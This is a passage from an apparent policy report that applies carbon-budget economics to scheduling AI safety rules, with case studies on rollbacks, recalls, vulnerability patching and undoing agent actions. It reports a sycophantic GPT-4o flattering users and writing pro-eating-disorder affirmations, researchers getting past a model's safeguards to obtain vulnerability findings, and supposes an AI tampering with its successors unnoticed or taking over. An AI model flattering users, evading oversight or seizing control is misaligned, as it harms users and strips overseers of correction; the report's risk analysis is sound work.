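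### When part of the harm is permanent

Clerks can correct a false allergy, but they cannot undo an injury that it has already caused. Suppose 20 percent of the harm from deployment is residual harm and clerks can repair the other 80 percent. Let the price of a unit of permanent harm start at 100 and rise by 5 percent a year under Hotelling's rule, while repair costs a constant 30 per unit. The combined price is

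0.2 × 100 × exp(0.05t) + 0.8 × 30

The combined price starts at 44 and reaches about 57 after ten years, growing by about 2.6 percent a year on average. The price of fully permanent harm would rise from 100 to 165 over the same period, so the rules should tighten about half as fast as they would for fully permanent harm.

The price grows faster over time because only its permanent part rises. That part makes up 45 percent of the price at the start and 58 percent after ten years. Over a much longer period, the price would grow at close to 5 percent, even though clerks could still repair most of the harm.

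The starting price of 100 also depends on the cap. Suppose 100 is the price when all harm is permanent, benefits are constant, and the country caps permanent harm at 10 percent over ten years. If only a fifth of the harm is permanent, each unit of risk uses up a fifth as much of the cap, so the cap hardly restricts deployment. The price of permanent harm falls to about 5, and the combined price stays between 25 and 26. The permitted risk of permanent and repairable harm together would be about 5 percent a year throughout.

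The country would have to lower its cap on permanent harm to about 5.1 percent to keep that price at 100. Once it learns that most of the harm is repairable, it can either keep the old cap and permit far more deployment at a nearly constant price, or lower the cap, in which case the rules tighten over time.

### When repair is slow, scarce or getting cheaper

A fixed delay makes repair less valuable but does not favour stricter rules either early or late. With errors that do not spread and clerks who charge $300 per correction, the cost of an error rises from $300 to $322 if the clerks take a year to find it. That cost can never exceed $400, the cost of leaving the error alone. Keohane and colleagues also find that their main results hold with a fixed delay in restoration.

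Delay in finding errors causes more trouble when the number left uncorrected is limited, because the country does not know how many it has. It must tighten the rules before the known errors reach the limit, to leave room for those it has not yet found.

Limited repair capacity has a similar effect to delay. If clerks have a two-year backlog, one more error costs $339, because it leaves one more error uncorrected until the backlog clears. As the hospital trains more clerks, the backlog shrinks and the cost falls back to $300. Growing repair capacity is therefore a reason for strict rules early on. Clerks' unused time also can't be saved for later, so it makes little sense to cause very few errors for five years and then more than the clerks can correct.

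The conclusion reverses if repair uses up something that cannot be replaced. Keohane and colleagues give landfills as an example. A city can cap a full landfill and turn it into a park, but it then needs a new site, and the cheap sites run out. The price of waste today should therefore include the higher cost of later sites. As with an exhaustible resource, the price of using up a cheap site rises over time.

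The prospect of repairing harm later affects decisions before the capacity to repair it exists. The German research project Ariadne (2026) modelled what would happen if the European Union let companies use carbon removal to meet their obligations under its emissions trading system. Delays in building infrastructure would raise the carbon price by 77 percent. Phasing in removal by 2035, up to 40 million tonnes a year from 2039, would limit the increase to 27 percent. Starting in 2030 and reaching 80 million tonnes by 2039 would cancel the increase. Carbon prices would fall well before removal entered the system, because companies would expect it. If an AI regulator relaxed its rules because it expected future repair capacity, and that capacity never arrived, it would already have permitted more harm.

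Falling repair costs also lower the price of risk today, but they lower it more for later errors. Suppose a correction costs $600 now and gets 10 percent cheaper each year. After about four years, it costs less than the $400 cost of leaving an error alone, but the hospital should still wait because the correction will be cheaper the next year. It should begin correcting errors after 7.4 years, when a correction costs $286. The price of risk falls from $382 at the start to $221 in year ten, so the rules should be strictest at the start.

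This holds because errors do damage until they are corrected. If they did no damage in the meantime, and the country had to meet its limit only at the end, it could make all the corrections when they were cheapest. The price would then start low and rise at the discount rate, and the rules would tighten over time.

The table assumes that benefits do not grow, so both measures of strictness give the same schedule. If benefits grew, permitted risk would rise over time, except where a limit on uncorrected harm holds it down.

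| Kind of harm and repair | Price of risk | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent, with a fixed total | Rises at r | Rising |
| Heals by itself, no limit | Constant at θ/(r + δ) | Constant |
| Heals by itself, with a limit on its peak | Rises at r + δ, then constant | Rising steeply, then constant |
| Worth repairing at once at constant cost c | Constant at c | Constant |
| Harmless below a limit, repairable at cost c | Rises at r up to c, then constant | Rising, then constant |
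| Periodic repair at a fixed cost | Rises after each repair, then falls | Tightens, then loosens before the next repair |
| Spreads for an equally long time at every date | Constant but higher | Constant |
| Spreads, while detection gets faster | Falls | Front-loaded |
| 20 percent permanent, 80 percent repairable at constant cost | Rises by about 2.6 percent a year | Rising slowly |
| Repair after a fixed delay | Constant but slightly higher | Constant |
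| Repair capacity grows and clears a backlog | Falls | Front-loaded |
| Repair uses up a finite resource | Rises | Rising |
| Repair gets cheaper while harm does damage | Falls | Front-loaded |

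## Which harms from AI deployment can be corrected, and how quickly?

The best schedule for safety rules depends on how soon people notice a harm, how long they need to correct it and how much of it remains afterward. Some harms stop when a company withdraws the AI system. Others continue until someone repairs the damage, and some leave a lot of damage even after the best repair. After an AI takeover, nobody could correct anything. Real incidents often belong to more than one of these groups.

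### Withdrawing a system

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o in ChatGPT that turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see a problem. That night they changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

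Testing before the release had missed the problem because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway. It recognised the mistake within days, probably because anyone could see the flattery, and a subtler fault could last much longer.

ChatGPT had about 500 million active users when OpenAI rolled back its GPT-4o update, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). Restoring the old version did not change the replies users had already read. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger for a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people acted on replies like these.

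A company can also withdraw a model without correcting any harm. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

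Anthropic investigated and found that weaker models, including some from its competitors, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit code. The suspension therefore kept most customers from using Fable 5 for 19 days but didn't prevent anyone from obtaining the exploit. A new filter corrected the weakness, blocking the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so it still inconveniences customers now that the model is back.

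Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has repeatedly restricted its service while engineers worked on a fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, describes one case. On 11 and 19 April 2026, Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had changed its procedures. On 18 May, seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction near San Francisco, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June.

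Restrictions like these can take effect much faster than a permanent fix. After an empty Waymo car encountered a flooded road on 20 April, the company changed how its cars operated the same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

Waymo's trouble on freeways continued after the June update. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that in November, California barred Waymo from its freeways over a series of incidents in construction zones, and the company halted freeway trips across the country. Waymo also issued two new recalls. For Waymo, a recall means formally reporting a defect and updating the software. The recalls affected 4,488 cars, Waymo's entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). When Waymo announced them, it was still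 working on the remedy for closed freeway lanes.

Waymo kept its cars running while it worked on a fault in how they responded to school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release from August 2025. After stopping for a school bus, cars sometimes drove on while its lights were still flashing, because the software classified them as being in its way. The first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo finished updating all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November.

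Three days later, the school district in Austin asked Waymo to stop driving there while children got on and off buses. The district told CBS News that Waymo refused (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had come after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The correction took eight weeks if counted to the update, or about half a year if counted to the last citation. Waymo reported no collisions from this fault or from the incidents behind the November freeway recall, so in both cases it was trying to remove a danger before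 anyone got hurt.

### Patching software flaws

Withdrawing an AI model does little about dangers that exist outside it, such as software flaws. Many of these flaws are older than the models that now make them easier to find, both for attackers and for the people who maintain the software. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview so they can find and patch flaws before attackers have similar models. Anthropic also scans open-source software and reports vulnerabilities to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers.

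Maintainers cannot keep up with the vulnerabilities Anthropic reports to them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for 22 May, when it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a known patch tripled to 4,458. Over those five months, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched just over three. By this report's calculation, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog at that pace, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

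The security firm VulnCheck counted fewer fixes than Anthropic did. It found 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only 15 of the fixes had appeared since early September, as VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes. According to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's figure of 629 includes every flaw that maintainers have patched, even if they never answered the report, while VulnCheck counts only flaws labeled "fixed" in the ledger. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Most of the reported flaws have no known patch by either count.

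Some of the reports in the backlog are false. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe a vulnerability. But maintainers have to spend time on a false report before they can dismiss it.

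The speed of repair depends heavily on who does it. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) put the average time to patch a serious vulnerability at two weeks, presumably excluding those still unpatched. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down its reports. Firms using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the firms were also working on their own code and did not have to coordinate with volunteers. Repair capacity therefore limits how quickly vulnerabilities can be fixed, and if that capacity grows over time, its growth is a reason for stricter rules early on.

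A patch protects only the people who install it, so Anthropic usually gives users about 45 days after a patch is released to install it before publishing details of the flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that the median time from the disclosure of a flaw to a working attack has fallen sharply from 771 days in 2018. The known damage from the flaws Anthropic has found is still small. VulnCheck credits the company with 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and knows of attacks that used two of them.

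### Undoing what an agent has done

AI agents can also cause harm by deleting files, sending messages or changing who has access to a database. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts such actions into five classes by how well people can recover from them, and also rates 536 tools that agents can use.

| Class | Chance of recovery | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0: no effect | The action changes nothing outside the agent | 333 |
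| R1: restorable | The user or agent can restore the earlier state exactly | 31 |
| R2: compensable | A further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | 18 |
| R3: hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4: irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are classed as irreversible. The figures don't show how often agents use each tool, so the share of agents' actions that are irreversible may differ. The ratings are also drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, only half of the reviewed ratings matched the drafts. Nearly all the rest were higher, meaning that recovery looked harder.

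An action counts as restorable only if someone has recorded the full earlier state, the user or agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it, which rules out leaks.

Restoring an earlier state can itself do harm. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit, but if both had changed the same line, merging could not separate the changes and left the file as it was.

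The researchers found the same problem in a database. Deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that someone had added later, although the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. The result was worse in Git, a program for tracking versions of code. After another contributor saved a newer version, the usual undo command removed that version from the top of the project's history and left the agent's version in place.

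Restoring a backup gets harder with delay, even if the original mistake does not spread. If an agent enters a false allergy in March and the hospital restores its February backup in May, the hospital also loses everything doctors wrote since that backup. Clerks can instead correct the entry by hand, but only if they know which one is wrong.

One precaution is to make agents ask permission before doing anything they cannot undo exactly. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to records of 1,209 harmless runs by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It would have interrupted the agent about 1.6 times per run. The records cannot show whether people would consider each request or approve it automatically.

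*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes rollback tools as part of the systems that agents work with. A firm can benefit from these tools even if few others adopt them, whereas identification for agents is useful only if other parties recognise it.

### Leaks, deaths and published models

In March 2023, a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI took the service offline and fixed the bug the same day. The bug may also have exposed some payment details of 1.2 percent of paying subscribers active during a nine-hour period. Banks can replace exposed cards, but OpenAI could not undo the disclosure of titles that other users had already read.

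A death cannot be corrected, however quickly a company responds. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber suspended its road tests in every city within about a day and later reached a settlement with her family. The suspension protected other people and the settlement provided some compensation, but almost all of the harm remained.

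A developer cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o because it ran the model on computers it controlled. After that episode, the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that an open-source model cannot be rolled back. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them online. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people had already downloaded them. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, or train it further to remove its refusals.

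Once people can download an equally capable open model, withdrawing a closed one no longer keeps its abilities from anyone, so the lag between closed and open models determines how long withdrawal can work. In May 2026, Anthropic expected many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview "soon", which is too vague to put a number on the lag. It is also hard to measure how far published weights have spread, because download counts include repeat downloads and miss the copies that people pass on.

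Copies of a published model may last forever, but the harm they can do may decrease. A model that finds software flaws becomes less dangerous as people patch them, and attackers may switch to newer models. But people also find better ways to use old models, and some dangers can't be fixed quickly. If a published model could help someone make a new pathogen, developing and distributing a vaccine would take much longer than updating a program.

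### When nobody can correct anything

An AI takeover belongs in a separate group because it has never happened, so there are no correction times to report. The time that matters is between the first warning and the last moment when people can still act, and nobody knows how long that would be.

Waghmare and Sufi's system handles a much smaller version of this problem by making sure it can undo an action before allowing it. If the system could not first save a copy of a file, it treated the planned edit as irreversible and held it back. Their suggested policy lets an agent take an irreversible action only if a human authorises it.

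### Does correction get harder as AI spreads?

The times below begin with the first known event or the release, and some are approximate.

| Case | Time to detection | Time to correction after detection | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | 3 days | 2 days | Advice people had already read |
| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, 2026 | At most 3 days | 19 days, with the model suspended | More false alarms from the filter |
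| Waymo in construction zones, 2026 | 9 days | 10 weeks | Further trouble with closed lanes |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025 | 1 to 6 weeks | 3 to 7 weeks for the update | Further violations |
| Flaws reported to open-source maintainers, 2026 | Unknown | 2 weeks on average for serious flaws, as of May | 4,458 reports without a known patch |
| ChatGPT leak, 2023 | Hours | Hours | Information strangers had seen |
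| Uber test car, 2018 | Immediate | No correction possible | A death |
| LLaMA weights, 2023 | Days | No correction possible | Copies of the model |

The size of a deployment alone doesn't seem to make correction slower. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, despite ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus update and 13 days to install its freeway update on about a quarter more cars. Both companies controlled every copy of their software. Open-source patches take longer to reach everyone because many separate people have to write and install them.

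But the same delay in correcting a fault does more harm when more people use the system. If one in a million conversations with a chatbot leads to serious harm, a two-day delay causes two serious harms at a million conversations a day and 2,000 at a billion. The company would have to correct the fault a thousand times faster to keep the total at two. Users may also depend on a system so heavily that its owner hesitates to switch it off.

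More capable AI can make harms both harder and easier to correct. Better models find more flaws than people can fix, and faster agents can do more damage before anyone checks their work. But these abilities also help with repairs. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. It is unclear which effect will be stronger, especially for faults in the models themselves, which developers cannot always fix by changing a few lines of code.

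These cases are too few and too different to establish a trend. Most of the timelines also come from the companies responsible, which have reasons to present their response as quick and complete. The school-bus case shows the value of outside checks, since the correction looked finished in November 2025 until schools and regulators counted the later violations. The table omits harms that nobody has noticed, so detection is probably slower than these cases suggest.

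## How far does the comparison with carbon budgets hold?

Climate economists' reasoning about how to spread a fixed amount of carbon dioxide emissions over time applies best to the risk of an AI takeover. Peak warming depends mostly on the total carbon dioxide emitted by then, and hardly on when it was emitted. The chance of escaping a takeover, exp(−H), likewise depends only on the cumulative hazard H, not on when the hazard arose. Society can use part of either budget now or save it for later, and a single price links decisions at different dates.

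In other ways the two budgets differ, and some of the differences change the best schedule.

### Counting tonnes and judging probabilities

The owner of a power station can calculate its carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns. No instrument measures the hazard from a new AI model, so proposals modelled on carbon markets tend to limit computing power instead. In one such proposal, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026, Christoph points out that cloud companies already meter and bill computing by the hour. A regulator would cap the total computing power used for high-stakes training runs in a given period, and developers would need tradable permits for their share. Independent evaluators would set a risk multiplier for each developer, so that one with strong safeguards would need fewer permits for the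 same run.

Christoph cautions that "compute is not harm." The multiplier makes metered compute a closer measure of harm, but it requires evaluators to judge how dangerous a model is, which metering was supposed to avoid. If they underestimate the danger by a factor of ten, the developer buys a tenth of the permits it should.

The danger of a given amount of computing also changes over time. In Gan's scenario, AI does more and more of the research, so by the end of the 18 months the same computing power advances capability ten times as fast as at the start. Progress would therefore speed up under a constant cap on computing, and unless safety research kept up, the regulator would have to keep tightening the cap to hold the monthly risk steady.

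A cap's effect also depends on which computing it covers. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes an annual limit on the computing that companies use to serve consumers, but not on training. The proposal aims to improve efficiency, but the limit would also affect state hazard, the risk from systems already in use. Christoph's cap on training would mainly affect step hazard, the risk from advancing to stronger systems.

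Unlike a carbon budget, some caps slow growth without fixing a total. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes Plan A, a scenario by Larsen and colleagues in which countries limit the production of computing hardware and robots and sell tradable permits. In 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots, and a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. Production may still grow fourfold each year, according to the passages quoted in *plan a by ai 2040*. A country that has used up its carbon budget, by contrast, must stop emitting or start removing carbon dioxide.

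For other harms, even a rough unit is hard to find. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) favour taxes on measurable activities such as electricity use, but think discrimination and loss of privacy may be unsuitable for taxation altogether. A hospital can count leaked records, but the count doesn't measure the harm, because some leaked diagnoses may ruin a career and others have little effect.

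Carbon budgets also involve judgements of probability, since their size depends on the chance of failure that governments will tolerate. But a government can make that judgement once, when it sets the budget, and then count tonnes. An AI regulator has to judge a probability every time a company uses some of its allowance, and the company always has a reason to argue for a low estimate.

A regulator might manage with upper bounds on risk. Rocket engineers decide how many backups a critical system needs by estimating how often components fail, and an AI company could use a risk budget similarly to decide how many safeguards to build. However, a calculated bound covers only the failures somebody thought of. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998 even though it had sophisticated risk models and two Nobel-winning economists among its partners. Confidence in a number can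 even encourage people to take more of the risks that the model leaves out.

### Does surviving refill the budget?

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2026 still warms the planet in 2050, whereas a 1 percent risk of AI takeover in 2026 need not leave any physical trace if no takeover happens.

This difference matters for tradable "risk contracts", which would apply the carbon model to the risk of extinction. Everyone alive might receive an allowance of one in 10¹⁵, which comes to about eight in a million for the whole world. Anyone who wanted to run an experiment that might destroy humanity would first have to buy enough allowances from other people. Someone building an AI would have to give it part of their allowance, and the AI would have to stay within that share when building its successors.

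One objection is that people who survive a risk can decide afresh how much more to take. Someone who drives to the cinema on Friday takes a small chance of dying on the road. By Saturday that danger is over, and it would be odd to refuse another trip because the first had used up an allowance. Each trip is worth taking if its benefit exceeds its risk, so on this view a budget makes people either too cautious or too reckless.

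Supporters of the contracts can reply that the budget measures the share of possible futures people have put at risk, and surviving does not change that share. They can also point out that individuals often impose risks on everyone else. If a thousand people each accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the world in exchange for a large personal gain, the chance that at least one of them destroys it is about 63 percent.

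The two sides are partly answering different questions. A planner who weighs each risk directly against its benefit, as in Jones's model, doesn't need a record of past risks. If society survives a decade, its future is still at stake, and the planner repeats the calculation with current numbers. A planner who wants to cap the total risk does need the record. If society allows itself a 10 percent risk of catastrophe per decade and refills the budget whenever it survives, the chance of catastrophe over five decades is 41 percent. Keeping the total to 10 percent therefore means not refilling the budget, although the survivors will be tempted to. Climate policy has some protection against this temptation because the carbon dioxide already emitted stays in the air whatever a later government decides about the budget.

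### Adding up risks

A regulator should count cumulative hazard rather than probability, because probabilities, unlike tonnes, cannot add up to more than one. Correlation is a harder problem. Suppose, in an example made up for this report, that a hundred companies each deploy an AI system with a 1 percent chance of a flaw that leads to takeover. If the systems are unrelated, the chance that at least one has the flaw is 63 percent. If they are all copies of the same model, either all of them have the flaw or none do, so the chance is 1 percent. A market that required each company to buy permits for its own 1 percent would then charge for a hundred times the real risk. Charging only the first company would also be strange, since all hundred benefit. Carbon markets do not face this problem, because a second tonne of carbon dioxide causes about as much warming as the first, whoever emits it.

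Shared flaws look worse than unrelated ones when the harm can be repaired. Suppose a hundred hospitals each run one AI system, and each system has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that corrupts patients' records. On average one hospital is affected, whether the systems are unrelated or copies of one model. A team that can repair ten hospitals at once would almost never fall behind if the systems were unrelated, but with copies there is a 1 percent chance that all hundred hospitals need the team at the same time. A budget that counts only expected harm would treat the two cases as equal, even though the copies can cause a long backlog.

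### Several stocks instead of one

Carbon dioxide is a *stock pollutant*, meaning it accumulates and its damage depends on the total amount built up. Deploying AI builds up several stocks, and they behave differently.

Unrepaired damage, such as wrong entries in medical files, resembles a pollutant that breaks down or that people can clean up. Published capability is more like carbon dioxide, because copies of a model's weights stay in circulation.

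Dependence on AI is a third stock. In the *Cognitive Debt* (2026) model, people who let AI do more of their thinking lose some of their own ability, and society becomes more fragile the longer a calm period lasts. The best tax on replacing human thought with AI therefore rises during a calm period. This weakens the argument that survivors can start afresh, since years without an accident may leave them less able to cope with one.

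The hazard itself may also rise over time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) distinguishes decisive existential risk, such as a sudden takeover, from accumulative risk, in which the chance of extinction rises gradually. In one version of its calculations, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the yearly hazard, and in another the hazard rises towards a maximum. In both versions, an economy that has grown under AI faces a higher yearly hazard than it did before, even if nothing has gone wrong.

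Safety knowledge is the only stock in this group that helps. In Gan's scenario, the final model without any protection would be about 57 times as hazardous as the ceiling allows, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. Climate policy has a loose equivalent in clean technology, which makes it cheaper to avoid a tonne of emissions but doesn't reduce the damage done by each tonne emitted. Safety knowledge lowers the risk from the same deployment, so a fixed risk budget can allow more deployment after a period of successful research than before it.

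Two societies could each have used half of their risk budget, one by publishing powerful models and the other by testing models in secure laboratories and learning from them. They would face very different dangers afterwards, and a regulator who tracked only the remaining budget would miss the difference.

### A threshold nobody can see

The analysis so far assumes that a catastrophe happens at once or not at all. But an AI system could do something that leads to disaster months later, for instance by tampering with its successors without anyone noticing. Liski and Salanié analyse dangers with this kind of delay in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2026). In their model, a stock, such as greenhouse gas in the air, triggers a catastrophe when it passes an unknown level. The catastrophe follows after a random delay, and until then nobody can tell that it has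 been triggered.

The two economists use "legacy of the past" to mean the probability that past actions have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose a country raises the stock in a single jump to a level that people had thought 20 percent likely to be above the threshold, then holds it constant. Suppose also that a triggered catastrophe takes five years to arrive on average, with the same chance of arriving each year. The legacy is 20 percent right after the jump, 8.4 percent after five years without a catastrophe, and 3.3 percent after ten.

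Surviving therefore refills the budget in this model, but slowly, at a rate that depends on how long disasters take to arrive. If they took twenty years, five years without a disaster would lower the legacy only to 16 percent.

The best policy depends on two levels of the stock. One is the level at which a planner would stop going further if certain that nothing had been triggered yet. At that point, the gain from raising the stock a little equals

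a/(a + r) × h × D

Here D is the damage the catastrophe would do, h is the chance, per unit of further increase, that the threshold lies just ahead, a is the yearly rate at which a triggered catastrophe arrives, and r is the discount rate. The fraction a/(a + r) allows for the delay, and equals 0.8 when the delay averages five years and the discount rate is 5 percent. We call this the exploration level.

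The other is the level a planner would choose if certain that the catastrophe was already on its way. There is nothing left to trigger, so h drops out, and what matters is how much worse the catastrophe becomes if the stock is higher when it arrives. The gain from raising the stock then equals

a/(a + r) × D′

where D′ is the extra damage per unit of stock. Call this the bracing level.

If the exploration level is lower, cutting the stock does little to reduce the harm from a disaster. The best policy then never reduces the stock. A larger legacy leads the planner to stop at a higher level, because if disaster is probably coming anyway, people may as well enjoy the benefits until it does. In a pandemic example, infections settle between 50 and 110 in the model's units, and at a higher level if they rose quickly beforehand. In a carbon example, once the legacy passes a critical value, the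 planner emits as fast as possible forever, even though this makes the catastrophe certain.

If the bracing level is lower, cutting back does reduce the damage, and a planner with a large legacy should be cautious. A planner who takes over late in the pandemic, with infections at 230, imposes a complete lockdown at first. As time passes without a collapse of the health system, the planner gradually relaxes the rules and lets infections return to 230, but no higher. The lockdown lasts longer if the legacy is larger. In the carbon version, the planner likewise removes carbon dioxide for a period, lets it return to its old peak and then allows no further net emissions.

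Liski and Salanié do not discuss AI, but the distinction suggests two different responses to a period of reckless deployment. If a takeover would be equally bad however many AI systems were running when it began, D′ is zero and the optimal policy in the model is fatalism. If withdrawing systems would leave a hostile AI with fewer resources, the optimal policy can be to impose strict rules at once and loosen them as months pass without a takeover.

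The second response seems the better guide while people can still switch systems off. In the model, nothing can cancel a catastrophe once it is triggered, and lowering the stock cannot delay it. But withdrawing a real AI system that has begun to plan a takeover might prevent the takeover, which makes early strictness more valuable than the model implies. The argument is weaker for AI models with published weights, because regulators cannot reduce the number of copies.

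### Going over the limit and coming back

Climate overshoot is the closest parallel to correcting AI harm later. Like the hospital that lets errors build up to 13 percent before correcting them, it saves money at first but relies on a lot of repair at the end.

In the overshoot path that Strefler and colleagues modelled for 2°C, the world removes 18.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2100, about twice as much as on the path that never exceeds the carbon budget. But in 2050 it removes only 1.4 billion tonnes, compared with 2.7 billion on the other path. Overshooting therefore leaves the world with less practice at removal by mid-century, even though it will need to remove more later. If removal then falls short, the budget stays exceeded.

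Paying for the repair is also harder at the end. While countries still emit more than they remove, a carbon price on the remaining emissions can fund removal. Once removal exceeds emissions, it costs more than the carbon price raises. In a scenario where the price keeps rising at the discount rate after net zero, paying that price for all net removal would take 8.7 percent of world output in 2100. Capping the payment at $250 a tonne would reduce this to 1.2 percent. An AI company could similarly lack the revenue to repair years of harm if it had already withdrawn the product that caused it.

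The case for cutting emissions early gets stronger when climate models include limits on how quickly emissions can be cut or reversed. Hof, van der Wijst and van Vuuren (2021), in *The Impact of Socio-Economic Inertia and Restrictions on Net-Negative Emissions*, assume that economies change slowly, that countries can remove only a limited amount of carbon beyond what they emit, and that clean technology gets cheaper with use. Under these assumptions, the best carbon price starts more than twice as high as under Hotelling's rule, rises more slowly and may fall later in the century. Total costs are higher at first but much lower in the long run. A regulator who expects the capacity to correct AI harms to be scarce and slow to expand has similar reasons to start with strict rules.

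Returning below a temperature limit does not reverse all the effects of exceeding it. According to *Overconfidence in climate overshoot*, every 100 years above 1.5°C adds around 40 centimetres to the expected sea-level rise by 2300, which would be about 80 centimetres without overshoot. In the high-risk outcomes, the addition is about three times as large. *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C* notes that regional temperatures may not return to their earlier levels even if the global average does.

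The hospital's overshoot leaves lasting harm in the same way. Under the schedule that lets errors build up to 13 percent, the country exceeds its 10 percent limit for the last 2.8 years of the decade. Suppose the country has ten million records and one wrong record in a thousand injures a patient each year. The overshoot then injures about 420 more people than holding errors at the limit would, and correcting every excess error in year ten does not help them. Both the sea-level estimate and this calculation depend on how long the overshoot lasts, so fast correction is worthwhile even when it cannot undo everything.

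Partial reversal also has value in the climate case. Letting temperatures fall by 0.03 to 0.04°C a decade would avoid about 40 centimetres of sea-level rise by 2300, compared with holding them at their peak. But nobody can be sure how much carbon dioxide must be removed to reverse warming. On one emissions path, warming most likely peaks near 1.5°C without any net removal, yet in a quarter of the simulations of that path, returning to 1.5°C requires net removal of at least 400 billion tonnes by 2100.

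The comparison with carbon budgets is too pessimistic for some AI harms and too optimistic for others. OpenAI replaced its sycophantic model within days, while cooling the planet by a tenth of a degree may take decades. Leaked records and published models are harder to reverse than emissions, because people know how to remove carbon dioxide from the air but not how to recall information once it has spread.

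### Borrowing from software and radiation safety

Two budgets from outside climate policy may fit some AI harms better than carbon budgets do. One is the *error budget*, which software engineers use to decide how unreliable a service may be. If a website's target is to work 99.9 percent of the time, it may be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A team that has used up its 43 minutes usually stops releasing new features and works on reliability until the service is back within the target. The allowance resets each month, which makes sense because last month's outage is over.

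A hospital could treat its AI agents the same way, for example by allowing errors in one of every thousand updates and halting new uses of the agents when errors exceed that limit. The budget renews each month, and the hospital cannot save unused errors for a later month, when clerks might be unable to keep up. But the hospital should not use such a budget for leaks. If it let 0.1 percent of its records leak every month, 12 percent would be public after ten years, even though it had met its target every month.

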